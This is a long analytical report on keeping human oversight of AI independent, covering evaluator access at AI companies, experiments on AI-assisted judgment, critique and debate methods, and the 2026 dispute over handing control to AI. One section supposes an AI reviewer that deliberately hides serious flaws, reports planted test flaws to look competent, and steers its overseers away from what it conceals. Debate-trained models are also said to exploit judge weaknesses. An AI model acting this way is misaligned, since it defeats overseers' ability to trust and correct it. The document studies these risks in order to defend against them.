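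Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks more like contract work than outside evaluation.

Critics told NPR that these terms fall short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, said that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two seem able to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

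### When METR disagreed with Anthropic

METR's reviews show that an evaluator can depend on a company for access and still contradict it. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR found the evidence inadequate, for reasons that went beyond redactions or missing data:

- The report relied on a staff survey that was small, offered answers that were too coarse and framed its questions poorly.
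- It counted one missing answer as a "no".
- It considered whether AI could fully automate research, but overlooked the danger that AI might greatly speed up research before then.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6 and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating research in a key field.

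Non-public material from Anthropic helped METR make this assessment. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says it also drew on what METR had seen for its earlier review of Anthropic's Sabotage Risk Report on Opus 4.6, including five passages missing from the public version of that report, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. But METR could have made its last criticism without any non-public information, because it only had to reject Anthropic's framing of the problem.

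In November, METR published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August edition. METR again agreed that the risk had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. It could compare the public and private reports only because it had access to the private one. One difference concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic wrote "not yet by a factor of 2" in the public version. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, though it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

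Readers still have to take much of METR's work on trust. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important evidence it couldn't discuss. Readers can see roughly how much is missing, but they can't tell whether they would have drawn the same conclusion from it.

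### Independent organisations with the same tools

None of the letter's five conditions covers which AI tools an evaluator uses in its own work, so an evaluator could meet them all and still make the same errors as the company.

Suppose a company uses its own model to search its records for security incidents, and the model misses 20. A government agency that is organisationally independent of the company repeats the search with the same model and finds only two of them. One of the company's engineers finds 12 of the 20 with a simple script that lists every connection to an outside computer, because the script's errors are much less like the model's. However, the engineer's manager could keep those 12 incidents quiet, whereas nobody at the company could suppress the two that the agency found.

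Anthropic made a discovery like the engineer's when, while preparing files for METR, it found the break-in records that its AI agents had missed.

Better access could make an evaluator's errors more like the company's. The open letter asks companies to give evaluators the same relevant systems, data and tools that their senior staff have, and METR's team at Anthropic can use internal tools. If evaluators search a company's records with the company's AI, they may overlook what its staff overlooked. They can reduce this risk by copying out raw records and reading a random sample themselves.

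People outside the industry's network face the same question. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), Joe Bak-Coleman, a critic of AI evaluators, mapped the funders and staff that evaluators share with AI companies, and disclosed that he had used AI extensively to make the map. He linked the connections to their sources, so readers can check the ones he shows, but they can't use the links to tell whether the AI missed any.

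### Too close or too far away

Bak-Coleman thinks the shared funders and staff are enough to make the public doubt the evaluators, whatever their individual motives. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), he adds that the Forum's standard on conflicts of interest overlooks pending job offers and can't stop evaluators from softening a report to keep their access. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that the research centre where it works also hosts some of those employees. Kwak's theory gives reason to worry about these relationships, but METR's criticisms of Anthropic are evidence that they haven't silenced it.

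Evaluators' lack of power is a separate problem. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks. Julie Andersen Hill, a law school dean who studies banking regulation, objected that bank supervisors can stop a line of business or replace managers, while evaluators can only investigate and report (CNBC, relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”*, 2026). She said that if the company chooses the evaluators, controls what they see and can ignore them, they resemble an internal compliance department. She conceded that bank supervisors have failed to prevent major collapses and that critics often accuse them of being too close to the banks.

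There is some evidence that companies ignore evaluators. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examined 179 findings of significant risk from outside evaluations and found that companies made no specific, proportionate public response to 154 of them (86%). Companies may have fixed some of these problems without announcing it, so they ignored at most 86% of the findings.

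Two other critics question what access can achieve. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether Anthropic's approach will produce meaningful oversight. The title of a Brookings article, *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), distinguishes access from evidence, and the redacted METR assessment illustrates the difference. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, explains that access may not be enough even for the evaluators, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control and companies rarely make safety claims precise enough for anyone to verify.

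The main argument against keeping evaluators at a distance is that they then know too little. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught an incident in which OpenAI's systems attacked the AI company Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Such tests also miss models that companies use only internally and reveal little about whether a company's monitoring works. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to do embedded evaluations, but the Boeing case supports its view. The FAA staff who weren't told that MCAS had become more powerful were organisationally independent, but that didn't help them discover the change.

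## Proposals for keeping some judgment unassisted

Overseers can use AI assistants and still do part of their work without them. Proposals for doing this address different steps in the argument that oversight loses its independence. Some limit how often overseers judge with AI, or stop them from absorbing an assistant's errors. Others make the assistant's errors less likely to match those of the system being overseen.

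### Recording a verdict before seeing the AI's

The simplest rule is that overseers may consult an assistant only after writing down a verdict. This addresses the concern that they absorb the assistant's errors, since advice they haven't seen can't influence the verdict.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, ran an early experiment with 199 people online. Participants looked at photographs of meals and picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, helped by a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. Some saw its suggestion immediately. Others first had to answer alone, wait 30 seconds or click a button. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion immediately picked correctly 8% of the time, compared with 27% in the three slower designs and 49% for people with no AI.

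The three slower designs didn't differ significantly, so people who had answered first probably also gave up many correct answers when they saw a wrong suggestion. Requiring people to answer first protects their first verdict better than their final one, and an agency that keeps only the final verdict loses much of the benefit.

Experts who give their own answer before seeing an AI's may be reluctant to change it. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI. Eleven saw the AI's findings from the start, and eight made their own diagnoses first. When the AI flagged a problem, those who saw its findings from the start reported the problem 71% of the time, and those who diagnosed first reported it 65% of the time. Diagnosing first took no longer on average. But the radiologists who did so changed only 70 of 10,560 answers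 after seeing the AI's, although the AI alone was more accurate than either group. Huang, Xiao and Wang (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment*, propose a similar procedure for accountants but haven't yet tested it. They warn that people can become anchored to their own first error.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 70 doctors. Those who saw the AI's diagnosis first scored 85% overall, not significantly different from the 82% scored by those who diagnosed first. Both scores were better than the 75% that doctors achieved without AI. The doctors' answers also influenced the AI's. Doctors who went first pasted their answers into the AI, which had been told to analyse the case independently before considering them. In 48% of sampled cases, its diagnoses still included all three of the doctor's, compared with 3%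 when it hadn't seen any. An agency should therefore not show the assistant officials' first verdicts.

These trials give little reason to expect that the rule will improve final verdicts. Its main value for oversight is that it records what each official concluded alone. The form should offer "can't tell" as an answer, because the experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* showed that people with AI advice rarely admit ignorance.

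### Two readers in breast screening

In many European breast screening programmes, two people read each mammogram. Some centres hide the first reader's decision from the second. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared hiding the decision with showing it, using records of 1.1 million women in England. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman for more tests after her first screening, the second agreed 74.7% of the time if they could see that decision and 69.8% if they couldn't. When the first reader saw nothing wrong, hiding the decision made no difference.

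This gives qualified support for hiding verdicts. The second readers followed colleagues who had flagged a possible cancer, but the greater danger in AI oversight is that people will accept an AI's mistaken report that nothing is wrong. It was also unclear whether hiding decisions changed the number of cancers found, and the centres that hid them may have differed in other ways.

A second reader who works alone finds cancers that the first reader missed. In 99,013 screenings described in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, first readers found 616 cancers. Second readers recalled another 612 women and found 82 more cancers among them.

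Such a procedure can include AI without letting it influence the first readings. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) hid the AI's results from two radiologists until a consensus meeting, which discussed every case that either radiologist or the AI had flagged. Of 115 cancers, the AI alone found 10 and the radiologists alone found 13. Including the AI's flags increased the number of cases the meeting had to consider from 1,403 to 2,264.

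### Reserving people or decisions for unassisted work

An agency could also have some panel members work without AI throughout. The concern about independence assumes that overseers form their judgments with AI, and these members would not. This can help the panel even if they become less accurate individually.

In the earlier panel of eleven, each overseer is right 76% of the time with a shared assistant and 70% without one. If five of them stop using it, the majority's accuracy rises from 81% to about 87%. The panel does slightly worse when the assistant is right, but when the assistant is wrong, the chance of a correct majority rises from 6% to 41%.

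Reserving decisions is harder because someone has to choose which ones. Ghanem suggests criteria such as how serious the harm would be and whether anyone could undo it. He would always have people decide what a system is supposed to do and which remaining risks to accept, but he would let a machine draft changes to the specification. That protects human authority better than it protects independence, since an official who edits a draft may never think of what it omits. An agency could instead reserve the first approval of each new use for unassisted judgment, because there are no earlier cases to reveal the gaps in a draft.

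### Practice, recertification and planted errors

Unassisted verdicts are useful only if officials can still judge well without AI. The studies of pilots and learners give some reason to require practice, but no trial has shown how much people overseeing AI need. Ghanem recommends regular practice without AI and periodic tests of how many planted flaws each reviewer catches unaided. An agency could require reviewers to pass such a test to keep their jobs.

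If a file takes two days with an AI assistant and four without, doing one file in ten unaided adds 10% to an official's workload. Old files with known outcomes are best for learning because the official finds out what they missed. Doing current files unaided gives the agency an extra independent check, but the correct answer may take years to emerge.

An agency can also routinely plant errors in ordinary, assisted work to check whether reviewers are absorbing the assistant's mistakes. An official who accepts everything will miss the planted errors too. Suppose an agency plants ten errors a month and investigates whenever a reviewer catches five or fewer. A reviewer who normally catches 80% would trigger an investigation in about 3% of months, while one whose rate has fallen to 50% would trigger one in about 62%. Someone has to keep a confidential list of the planted errors and remove them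 before anyone acts on the file.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that organisations respond to missed errors with a break, a different task or retraining. Their other proposals for organisations whose staff oversee AI agents include:

- moving people between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task;
- enforcing breaks, and sharing long or high-stakes work among several people;
- giving the job to people with enough expertise to judge the agent's work;
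- keeping oversight separate from anyone who benefits when the agent gets approval;
- removing targets that reward speed or volume, and rewarding careful review instead.

Many of these measures work even when overseers don't notice that they are tired. But they are mostly inferences from research on automation, and Mitchell and colleagues haven't tested them together.

### Different assistants and tools that don't learn

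An agency could forbid officials from checking a model with an assistant from the same developer, because the assistant may share the model's errors. Models from different companies still make many of the same mistakes, so the rule alone would do little for accuracy. It would, however, prevent a company from changing its regulator's assistant through an ordinary software update.

Tools that follow fixed rules, such as the script described earlier that tallies patients' ages, are a stronger safeguard where they apply. Ghanem would let machines do more without human approval when such a tool can verify the result, which would leave people more time to ask whether the test is the right one. Writing the tools costs money, and they find only the kinds of flaws someone anticipated.

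### Disclosing the use of AI

Disclosing the use of AI helps other people decide how much weight to give a judgment, though it doesn't make the judgment more independent. For example, if two reports on a safety claim came from the same model, readers who were told this would know not to count them as independent.

"AI assisted with this decision" is too vague for that purpose. A useful note would name the model and version, describe what it did, and state whether the official had reached a decision before using it. Huang and colleagues propose that accountants link each AI claim to its source and explain which advice they accepted or rejected. The same kind of record would let a court or legislature trace an official's judgment back to the evidence, but it would require more paperwork.

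### Technical staff on the public payroll

Public bodies could rely less on both AI assistants and industry if they employed more experts. In *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, Moran (2026) argues for rebuilding the Office of Technology Assessment, a non-partisan body that advised Congress from 1974 until it closed in 1995 under House Speaker Newt Gingrich. It covered subjects from acid rain to the accuracy of polygraphs, so members had a good source of information besides the industry concerned. Moran writes that six of the largest technology companies together now employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress.

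A new office could question a company's choice of tests and run its own. But the old one closed long before chatbots could write policy analyses, so its record can't show whether such an office would stay independent now. Its staff would have access to the same AI assistants as everyone else, so they would need some of the other safeguards too. The new office would also have to compete with AI companies for experts, and the legislature it advised could abolish it, as happened to the old one.

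### A three-person panel from start to finish

Suppose three officials must decide whether a company may release a model for use in hospitals. Under a procedure that combines several of the proposals, a secretary without a vote collects the forms, keeps the originals and makes sure that no AI assistant receives them.

| Day | What the members see | What they record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | One page on the model and its intended users | What evidence would show that it is safe |
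| 2–5 | The full 400-page report and the test results, with no AI and no discussion | A sealed verdict (approve, refuse or can't tell), with reasons |
| 6–7 | Two members use assistants from different developers, neither of them the applicant; the third keeps reading without one | A second verdict, and the page or test that justifies any change |
| 8 | All the verdicts, revealed together | Each objection and its answer, the final votes and any dissent |

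On the first day, one member writes that the tests should cover children. On the fifth day, the same member finds no children in the test results and records "can't tell", while the other two members approve. Those two members' assistants don't mention the gap, so they approve again on the seventh day. In a simple vote, the release would pass two to one.

The panel should therefore treat an objection as a question to answer with evidence. Here the secretary asks a technician to check the patients' ages, and the technician finds that every patient was an adult. The panel refuses permission until the company has tested the model on cases involving children. If many of the patients had been children, the panel could have dismissed the objection and recorded why. The panel would still vote on matters that evidence can't settle, such as whether the benefits justify the remaining risk.

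In the earlier example of assisted and unassisted reviewers, adding an unassisted reviewer could cut missed flaws from 36 to about 16. A majority vote would lose that benefit, because two assisted reviewers who missed the same flaws would outvote the unassisted one.

Objections have to be specific enough for someone to check. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026), pairs of experts settled disagreements between a human reader and an AI. The pairs overruled the AI in 93 cases where it had correctly flagged a woman with cancer for recall. In 36 of the 84 cases with enough information to compare locations, the AI had not marked the cancer correctly. Most of the 93 cancers were found only after the screening, so they may have been very hard to see.

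The procedure takes 24 working days of the members' time, and it still fails if none of them thinks of children. The panel would then have three independent but wrong approvals.

### Practical objections

Rules against using AI are hard to enforce. At ICML, more than a fifth of surveyed reviewers who were barred from using AI admitted using it. Everett and colleagues asked 43 doctors to answer first, and six didn't follow all the instructions even with a facilitator present. Reserved roles and disclosure are the hardest to enforce, because they usually depend on people's honesty. Recording a first verdict avoids this problem if officials do it in a supervised room, which is realistic for a panel of three but not for thousands of volunteer reviewers. Planted errors, supervised practice tests and fixed-rule tools also avoid it.

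Officials who have used AI for years may bring its assumptions to work they do without it, and rules about how they handle the current case can't undo that. A script still counts ages correctly whoever runs it, and planted errors can still reveal what officials overlook, provided some of the errors resemble the overseen system's own mistakes. First verdicts and reserved roles are weaker safeguards than they appear, but they keep some value as long as officials notice some things the AI misses. An agency can make this more likely by including people who learned about the risks from experience, such as a children's nurse on the hospital panel.

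Reviewers may also resent the extra work. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people tended to prefer and trust the designs with which they did worse when the AI was wrong. Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, had eight professionals mark brief awakenings in sleep recordings. Using AI as a later check improved their counts but took longer, and most preferred to have it from the start. But in Everett and colleagues' trial, 98% of the doctors who gave their own answer first enjoyed working with the AI. An agency could probably justify the extra effort for a few major decisions, but not for hundreds of routine ones a day. Planted errors may annoy people more than any other proposal, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance. Using the results only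 to decide who needs rest or training would help. Fixed-rule tools and in-house experts should cause little resentment.

The volume of work rules out a full panel for most decisions. Screening programmes face the same pressure, and AI can save them time even though it creates more disagreements. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, replacing one of two human readers with AI cut initial readings by 46% and raised the number of readings needed to settle cases by 60%. Total reading time still fell by 32%. Adding AI after people have read every case can also be manageable. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, AI flagged 1,345 cases for an additional human review. About 90% of these reviews took no longer than a routine reading, and the reviews led to 11 cancer diagnoses.

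When people can't read everything even once, an agency can still use fixed-rule tools and planted errors, and it can reserve a random sample for unassisted review. Ghanem predicts that at high volume, careful checks on a sample will catch more errors than asking people to approve every action. Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions a year, and 2% contain a kind of flaw that its assistant never flags. If officials review 200 random decisions unaided and recognise 60% of such flaws, they have a 91% chance of finding at least one. They would then know what the assistant misses, but nearly all of the roughly 200 flawed decisions would be in files nobody had read unaided.

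## Whether independent judgment is worth more than stronger AI-assisted oversight

Unassisted checks take time, and the people who make them miss flaws that an AI assistant would point out. Many AI safety researchers would therefore put the effort into AI-assisted oversight. Whether an agency should do the same depends largely on which flaws its other checks already catch.

### The case for assistance

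AI systems increasingly produce work that people can't check without AI help. In *The Silent Consensus* (2026), Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, describes critical vulnerabilities that AI systems had recently found in core internet infrastructure and that human reviewers had evidently missed. An unaided official would probably also miss similar flaws in equally complicated code written by an AI system.

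One remedy is a critique model, an AI that points out flaws in another AI's work. The overseer then checks a specific complaint, which is often easier than finding the flaw. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) reports that critique models in a 2024 study caught more bugs in AI-written code than unaided people did, but also reported some that didn't exist. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports that people working with CriticGPT, the best known of these models, did no better than CriticGPT alone.

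False alarms are still a problem. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* also cites a 2026 experiment in which AI reviewers found nearly all the flaws planted in statistical work but also flagged 17–50% of correct scripts. If one script in ten is flawed, 60–80% of the warnings would be false, and someone would have to check them.

Another method is debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner. This would give the honest side an advantage if lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. In 2023, debate worked better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see, but a 2024 study found no consistent benefit without that difference in knowledge.

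*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which 507 people judged claims about unfamiliar technologies before and after reading AI arguments. Accuracy rose from 41% to 58% among participants who read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. It barely changed (51% before and 49% after) among those who had a single AI adviser, which was assigned to argue for either the right or the wrong answer. But the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so part of its gain may be a return toward chance.

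*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a smaller gain of 6.9% for people judging claims about COVID-19. AI judges told to imitate particular kinds of people were more accurate than the people themselves (78.5% compared with 70.1%). That result alone is weak grounds for an agency to replace its human judges, because AI judges didn't benefit reliably from debate in Carro and colleagues' experiments. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while a small Google model fell from 72% to 48%.

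Independence also mattered within these debates. When several people read a debate and voted separately, the majority's accuracy rose from 43% to 62.5%, but discussing the debate afterwards didn't improve people's accuracy. In panels of seven copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up correct answers more often (16.5%) than wrong ones (8.6%). In panels of different models, they gave up correct answers less often (11.1%) than wrong ones (27.8%).

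Simpler methods have had less success. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told participants that a model was usually, but not always, right. Showing them arguments for both answers helped when the model was wrong, but didn't improve accuracy overall. In a second study, people who researched the model's answers online became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

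Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a promising 2022 experiment in which people talking to a model did better than the people or the model did alone. On factual questions, people may have answered what they knew and followed the model on the rest. That strategy stops working once the model knows everything its overseer does.

### When people and AI do worse together

People usually perform better with AI help than alone. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) combined results from 420 papers on generative AI and found an average improvement of 0.53 standard deviations. But in the experiments that also tested the AI alone, the person and AI together scored 0.35 standard deviations below the better of the two working alone.

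Vaccaro and colleagues found a similar pattern in their 2024 analysis, which mostly covered older kinds of AI. According to Margondai and colleagues, human-AI pairs beat their better member by 0.46 standard deviations when the person was stronger, but fell short of it by 0.54 when the AI was stronger. As AI improves, more overseers will be working with an AI that is stronger than they are.

In the 2026 analysis, results were also better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though this was only a correlation. AI agents did most of the work for the analysis, including choosing studies and extracting numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage and ran further checks with a second model from another family, but acknowledged that models from different families can make similar errors.

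Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested one way to divide fact-checking between people and AI. Their AI fact-checker judged 1,918 sentences from another AI's answers and was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of people working without it. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using the people's verdicts on those sentences and the AI's on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

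Accuracy rose further, to 91.3%, when people could see the AI's search results and selected quotations but not its reasoning or verdict. Showing them its verdict and confidence led them to rely on it too much. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), acknowledges that such over-reliance could cancel the benefit of having a person involved. Even the search results and quotations stopped helping as people became better at the task.

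Dividing work by the AI's confidence also leaves many errors unchecked. The figures imply that the AI was wrong about roughly 236 sentences, but only about 111 of those were among the 280 sent to people. The AI was confident about the other 125 or so, so nobody would check them under this arrangement.

### Why a weaker checker can add more

Suppose an AI reviewer misses 20 of a system's 100 flaws, and an agency can add one person to the review. With an AI assistant, the person catches 80 flaws, but only 2 of the 20 that the AI reviewer missed, because the assistant misses mostly the same flaws. Without an assistant, the person catches only 40 flaws, but these are spread evenly, so they include 8 of the 20.

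| Person added | Flaws the person catches | Of the AI reviewer's 20 misses, caught | Flaws left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | – | – | 20 |
| Assisted person | 80 | 2 | 18 |
| Unassisted person | 40 | 8 | 12 |

The unassisted person finds only 40 flaws to the assisted person's 80, but 8 of those 40 are flaws the AI reviewer misses. The assisted person adds only 2, because the AI reviewer also finds the other 78. Without a separate AI reviewer, the assisted person would do better, leaving 20 flaws compared with 60 for the unassisted person.

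In general,

flaws left = flaws the other checks miss × (1 − the new checker's catch rate on those flaws)

The first term is the same whoever the agency adds, so the agency should compare only how many of the flaws missed by the other checks each person would catch. Here, a person with AI assistance catches 10% of those flaws and a person without it catches 40%. The assisted person is the better choice only if the unassisted person would catch less than 10% of them, or fewer than 2 of the 20.

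Assuming an even spread is optimistic, because flaws that an AI misses are often hard for people to spot too. But some things are harder for one than for the other. Ghanem cites evidence that images altered to fool image-recognition models affect people much less, and mainly when they have very little time to look. In the earlier study of *Nature* papers, Kim and colleagues found that an AI reviewer raised 27.1% of the points in a human's review, about the same as a second human reviewer (25.8%). That comparison only covers criticisms the reviewers made, so it doesn't show how often they missed the same flaws.

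Unassisted review also takes longer, so an agency might be able to hire several assisted reviewers for the same money. If each assisted reviewer independently caught a tenth of the remaining flaws, the agency would need five to reduce 20 flaws to fewer than 12 (20 × 0.9⁵ = 11.8). Reviewers who share an assistant would probably duplicate one another's work, so the agency might need more than five.

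### How capability and deception change the comparison

A better AI reviewer leaves fewer flaws for anyone else to find. If it misses five flaws instead of 20, an unassisted person who catches 40% of the missed flaws finds two instead of eight. Those five are also likely to be especially hard to find. If the unassisted person catches only 5% of them while the assisted person still catches 10%, assistance becomes the better choice.

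The 10% break-even figure can change too, because it is the share of the AI reviewer's misses that the assisted person catches. Better critiques could raise it by explaining flaws that the person wouldn't otherwise understand. But people may also be less careful when their assistant is better. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which recruiters with a high-quality AI assessed CVs less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. If models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve, as Goel and colleagues found, even an assistant from another company will catch fewer of the AI reviewer's misses.

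Stronger assistance may not keep up with stronger AI systems either. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 study that tested oversight in four games, including debate. In all four, overseers succeeded less often as the system they oversaw became stronger.

If the AI reviewer hides flaws on purpose, average catch rates are no longer reliable. It could report the 80 flaws that would make it look competent and conceal those that people rarely notice. It might also report every flaw the agency planted to test it. An unassisted person who usually catches 40% of flaws might then catch none of the hidden ones. An assisted person would be worse off if the assistant were the same model, because it could steer them away from what it was hiding.

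An unassisted check can still be valuable here even if it catches few flaws. Suppose the AI reviewer hides ten serious flaws. A second reviewer whose checks it couldn't anticipate, with an independent 20% chance of noticing each flaw, has an 89% chance of finding at least one. An honest miss would leave the agency with one more flaw to fix, but evidence of deliberate concealment would cast doubt on everything the AI reviewer had approved. Because a hidden flaw looks much like an honest miss, the agency would have to investigate why the AI reviewer didn't report it.

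Debate is meant to help oversee dishonest systems because each debater has a reason to expose the other. Carro and colleagues cite one 2026 study in which models trained through debate learned to exploit weaknesses in the AI judge. In another, debate training made models less likely to cheat their scoring system than a standard method did. The first result is a reason to vary the judges so that a model can't easily learn their weaknesses.

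### What people keep when machines check better

Ghanem also looks beyond catching flaws and asks what people would still need to do if machines could supply the independence. He accepts that different models, fixed-rule tools and mathematical proofs can supply much of it, but argues that three functions remain with people: authority to decide what a system is for, accountability, and the power to stop it as a last resort.

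None of these requires someone to approve every action. When a machine must act too fast for human approval, Ghanem proposes that an accountable person define in advance an "action envelope", a set of reversible actions the machine may take alone, such as disconnecting a computer that is leaking data.

Checking a system against its specification can't reveal mistakes in the specification, but an AI could help find them. In the earlier hospital example, a model might well have mentioned children if asked what the safety tests should cover. Ghanem's stronger point about purpose concerns who is entitled to decide what the system should do, and it would hold even if the AI's suggestions were always excellent. That point doesn't require people to decide unaided, but they do need to understand the choice well enough to reject the AI's proposal.

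Accountability is a weaker reason to prefer unassisted judgment, because officials answer for a decision however they reached it. Ghanem bases the accountability function on current law and concedes that a country could arrange responsibility differently. He adds that accountable people need enough information, competence and time. However, an AI assistant may give them the information and time.

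The case for independence is stronger when it comes to the power to stop a system. Ghanem points out that an attacker who has corrupted a model has also corrupted every check that runs on it. He would allow an automatic device to trigger the stop if it worked independently and a person was responsible for its settings. The requirement of independence should also apply to the information officials rely on. An official who would otherwise see only the corrupted model's summaries needs another source, such as raw server logs or complaints from hospitals.

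Legitimacy is another reason to care who decides. Voters can question legislators and remove them, and may reasonably prefer a somewhat less accurate decision that they can contest. Legislators have always taken advice, so consulting an AI doesn't make a law illegitimate. Legitimacy becomes a serious concern when nobody in office can explain the advice or refuse it.

### The November 2026 dispute

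AI company leaders argued publicly about legitimacy in late 2026. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, Axios, 25 November 2026) reported that many people inside Anthropic thought humanity should give superintelligent AI some decision-making power. The argument is that once AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, withholding control from it becomes irrational or even unethical.

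Mills quoted Amodei as saying in February that "we really want to turn it over" in life-critical cases. She also noted that he had said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Anthropic replied that Amodei had often argued publicly for human control, and that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Other companies' leaders had already objected to a handover, without naming Anthropic. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said people shouldn't accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Ball told Mills that expecting a handover was extremely common in AI safety circles, though not everyone who expected it welcomed it. In a lecture that The Harvard Crimson reported in *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said people agree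 because they think it is inevitable. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an unnamed AI company employee who didn't prefer rule by a benevolent AI but thought it much better than everyone dying.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but had mixed views on letting it complete tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also said society might need to limit how autonomously AI builds its successors. Axios stood by its story, according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026).

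In a second article, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, Mills (2026) quoted Amodei's complaint that rivals repeated slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with him about the slogans. The stated positions were close, since Altman had also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Five days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* went further and called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (2026), the journalist Garrison Lovely objected to Amodei's appeal to democracy, arguing that nobody had voted for companies to build machines that replace people.

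Amodei's distinction between governance and tasks is hard to apply to oversight. Summarising a safety report is a task, and deciding whether a company may sell its model is governance, but the official in the hospital example made the decision by reading the summary. AI could therefore greatly influence government without anyone formally giving it power. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's related fear that people will no longer understand the systems that control finance, politics and science.

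### Who would choose which mix

People in different positions have reasons to prefer different mixes of AI-assisted and unassisted review. The preferences below follow from the arguments, not from a survey.

| Who is choosing | Likely preference | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Organisers of a conference with 20,000 papers | Mostly assisted review, with a small unassisted sample | They can't find enough experts to review every paper unaided |
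| A regulator approving a few dangerous systems a year | A separate AI review and an unassisted person | An assisted person would mostly repeat the AI review |
| A researcher who expects AI to far surpass people | Critiques and debate | Unaided people may catch almost none of the remaining flaws |
| A company that suspects its model of deception | Unassisted people chosen unpredictably, and fixed-rule tools | The model could mislead anyone who relies on it |
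| A citizen who cares most about self-government | Unassisted judgment about purposes and limits | The citizen would accept some loss of accuracy to keep the decision in human hands |

Companies that sell assistants also have a commercial reason to recommend them, whatever the catch rates.

The regulator and the researcher could agree on the rule for comparing checkers and still disagree about how many flaws an unaided person would catch that an AI reviewer had missed. An agency could test its own staff to find out, but the citizen's preference doesn't depend on the result.
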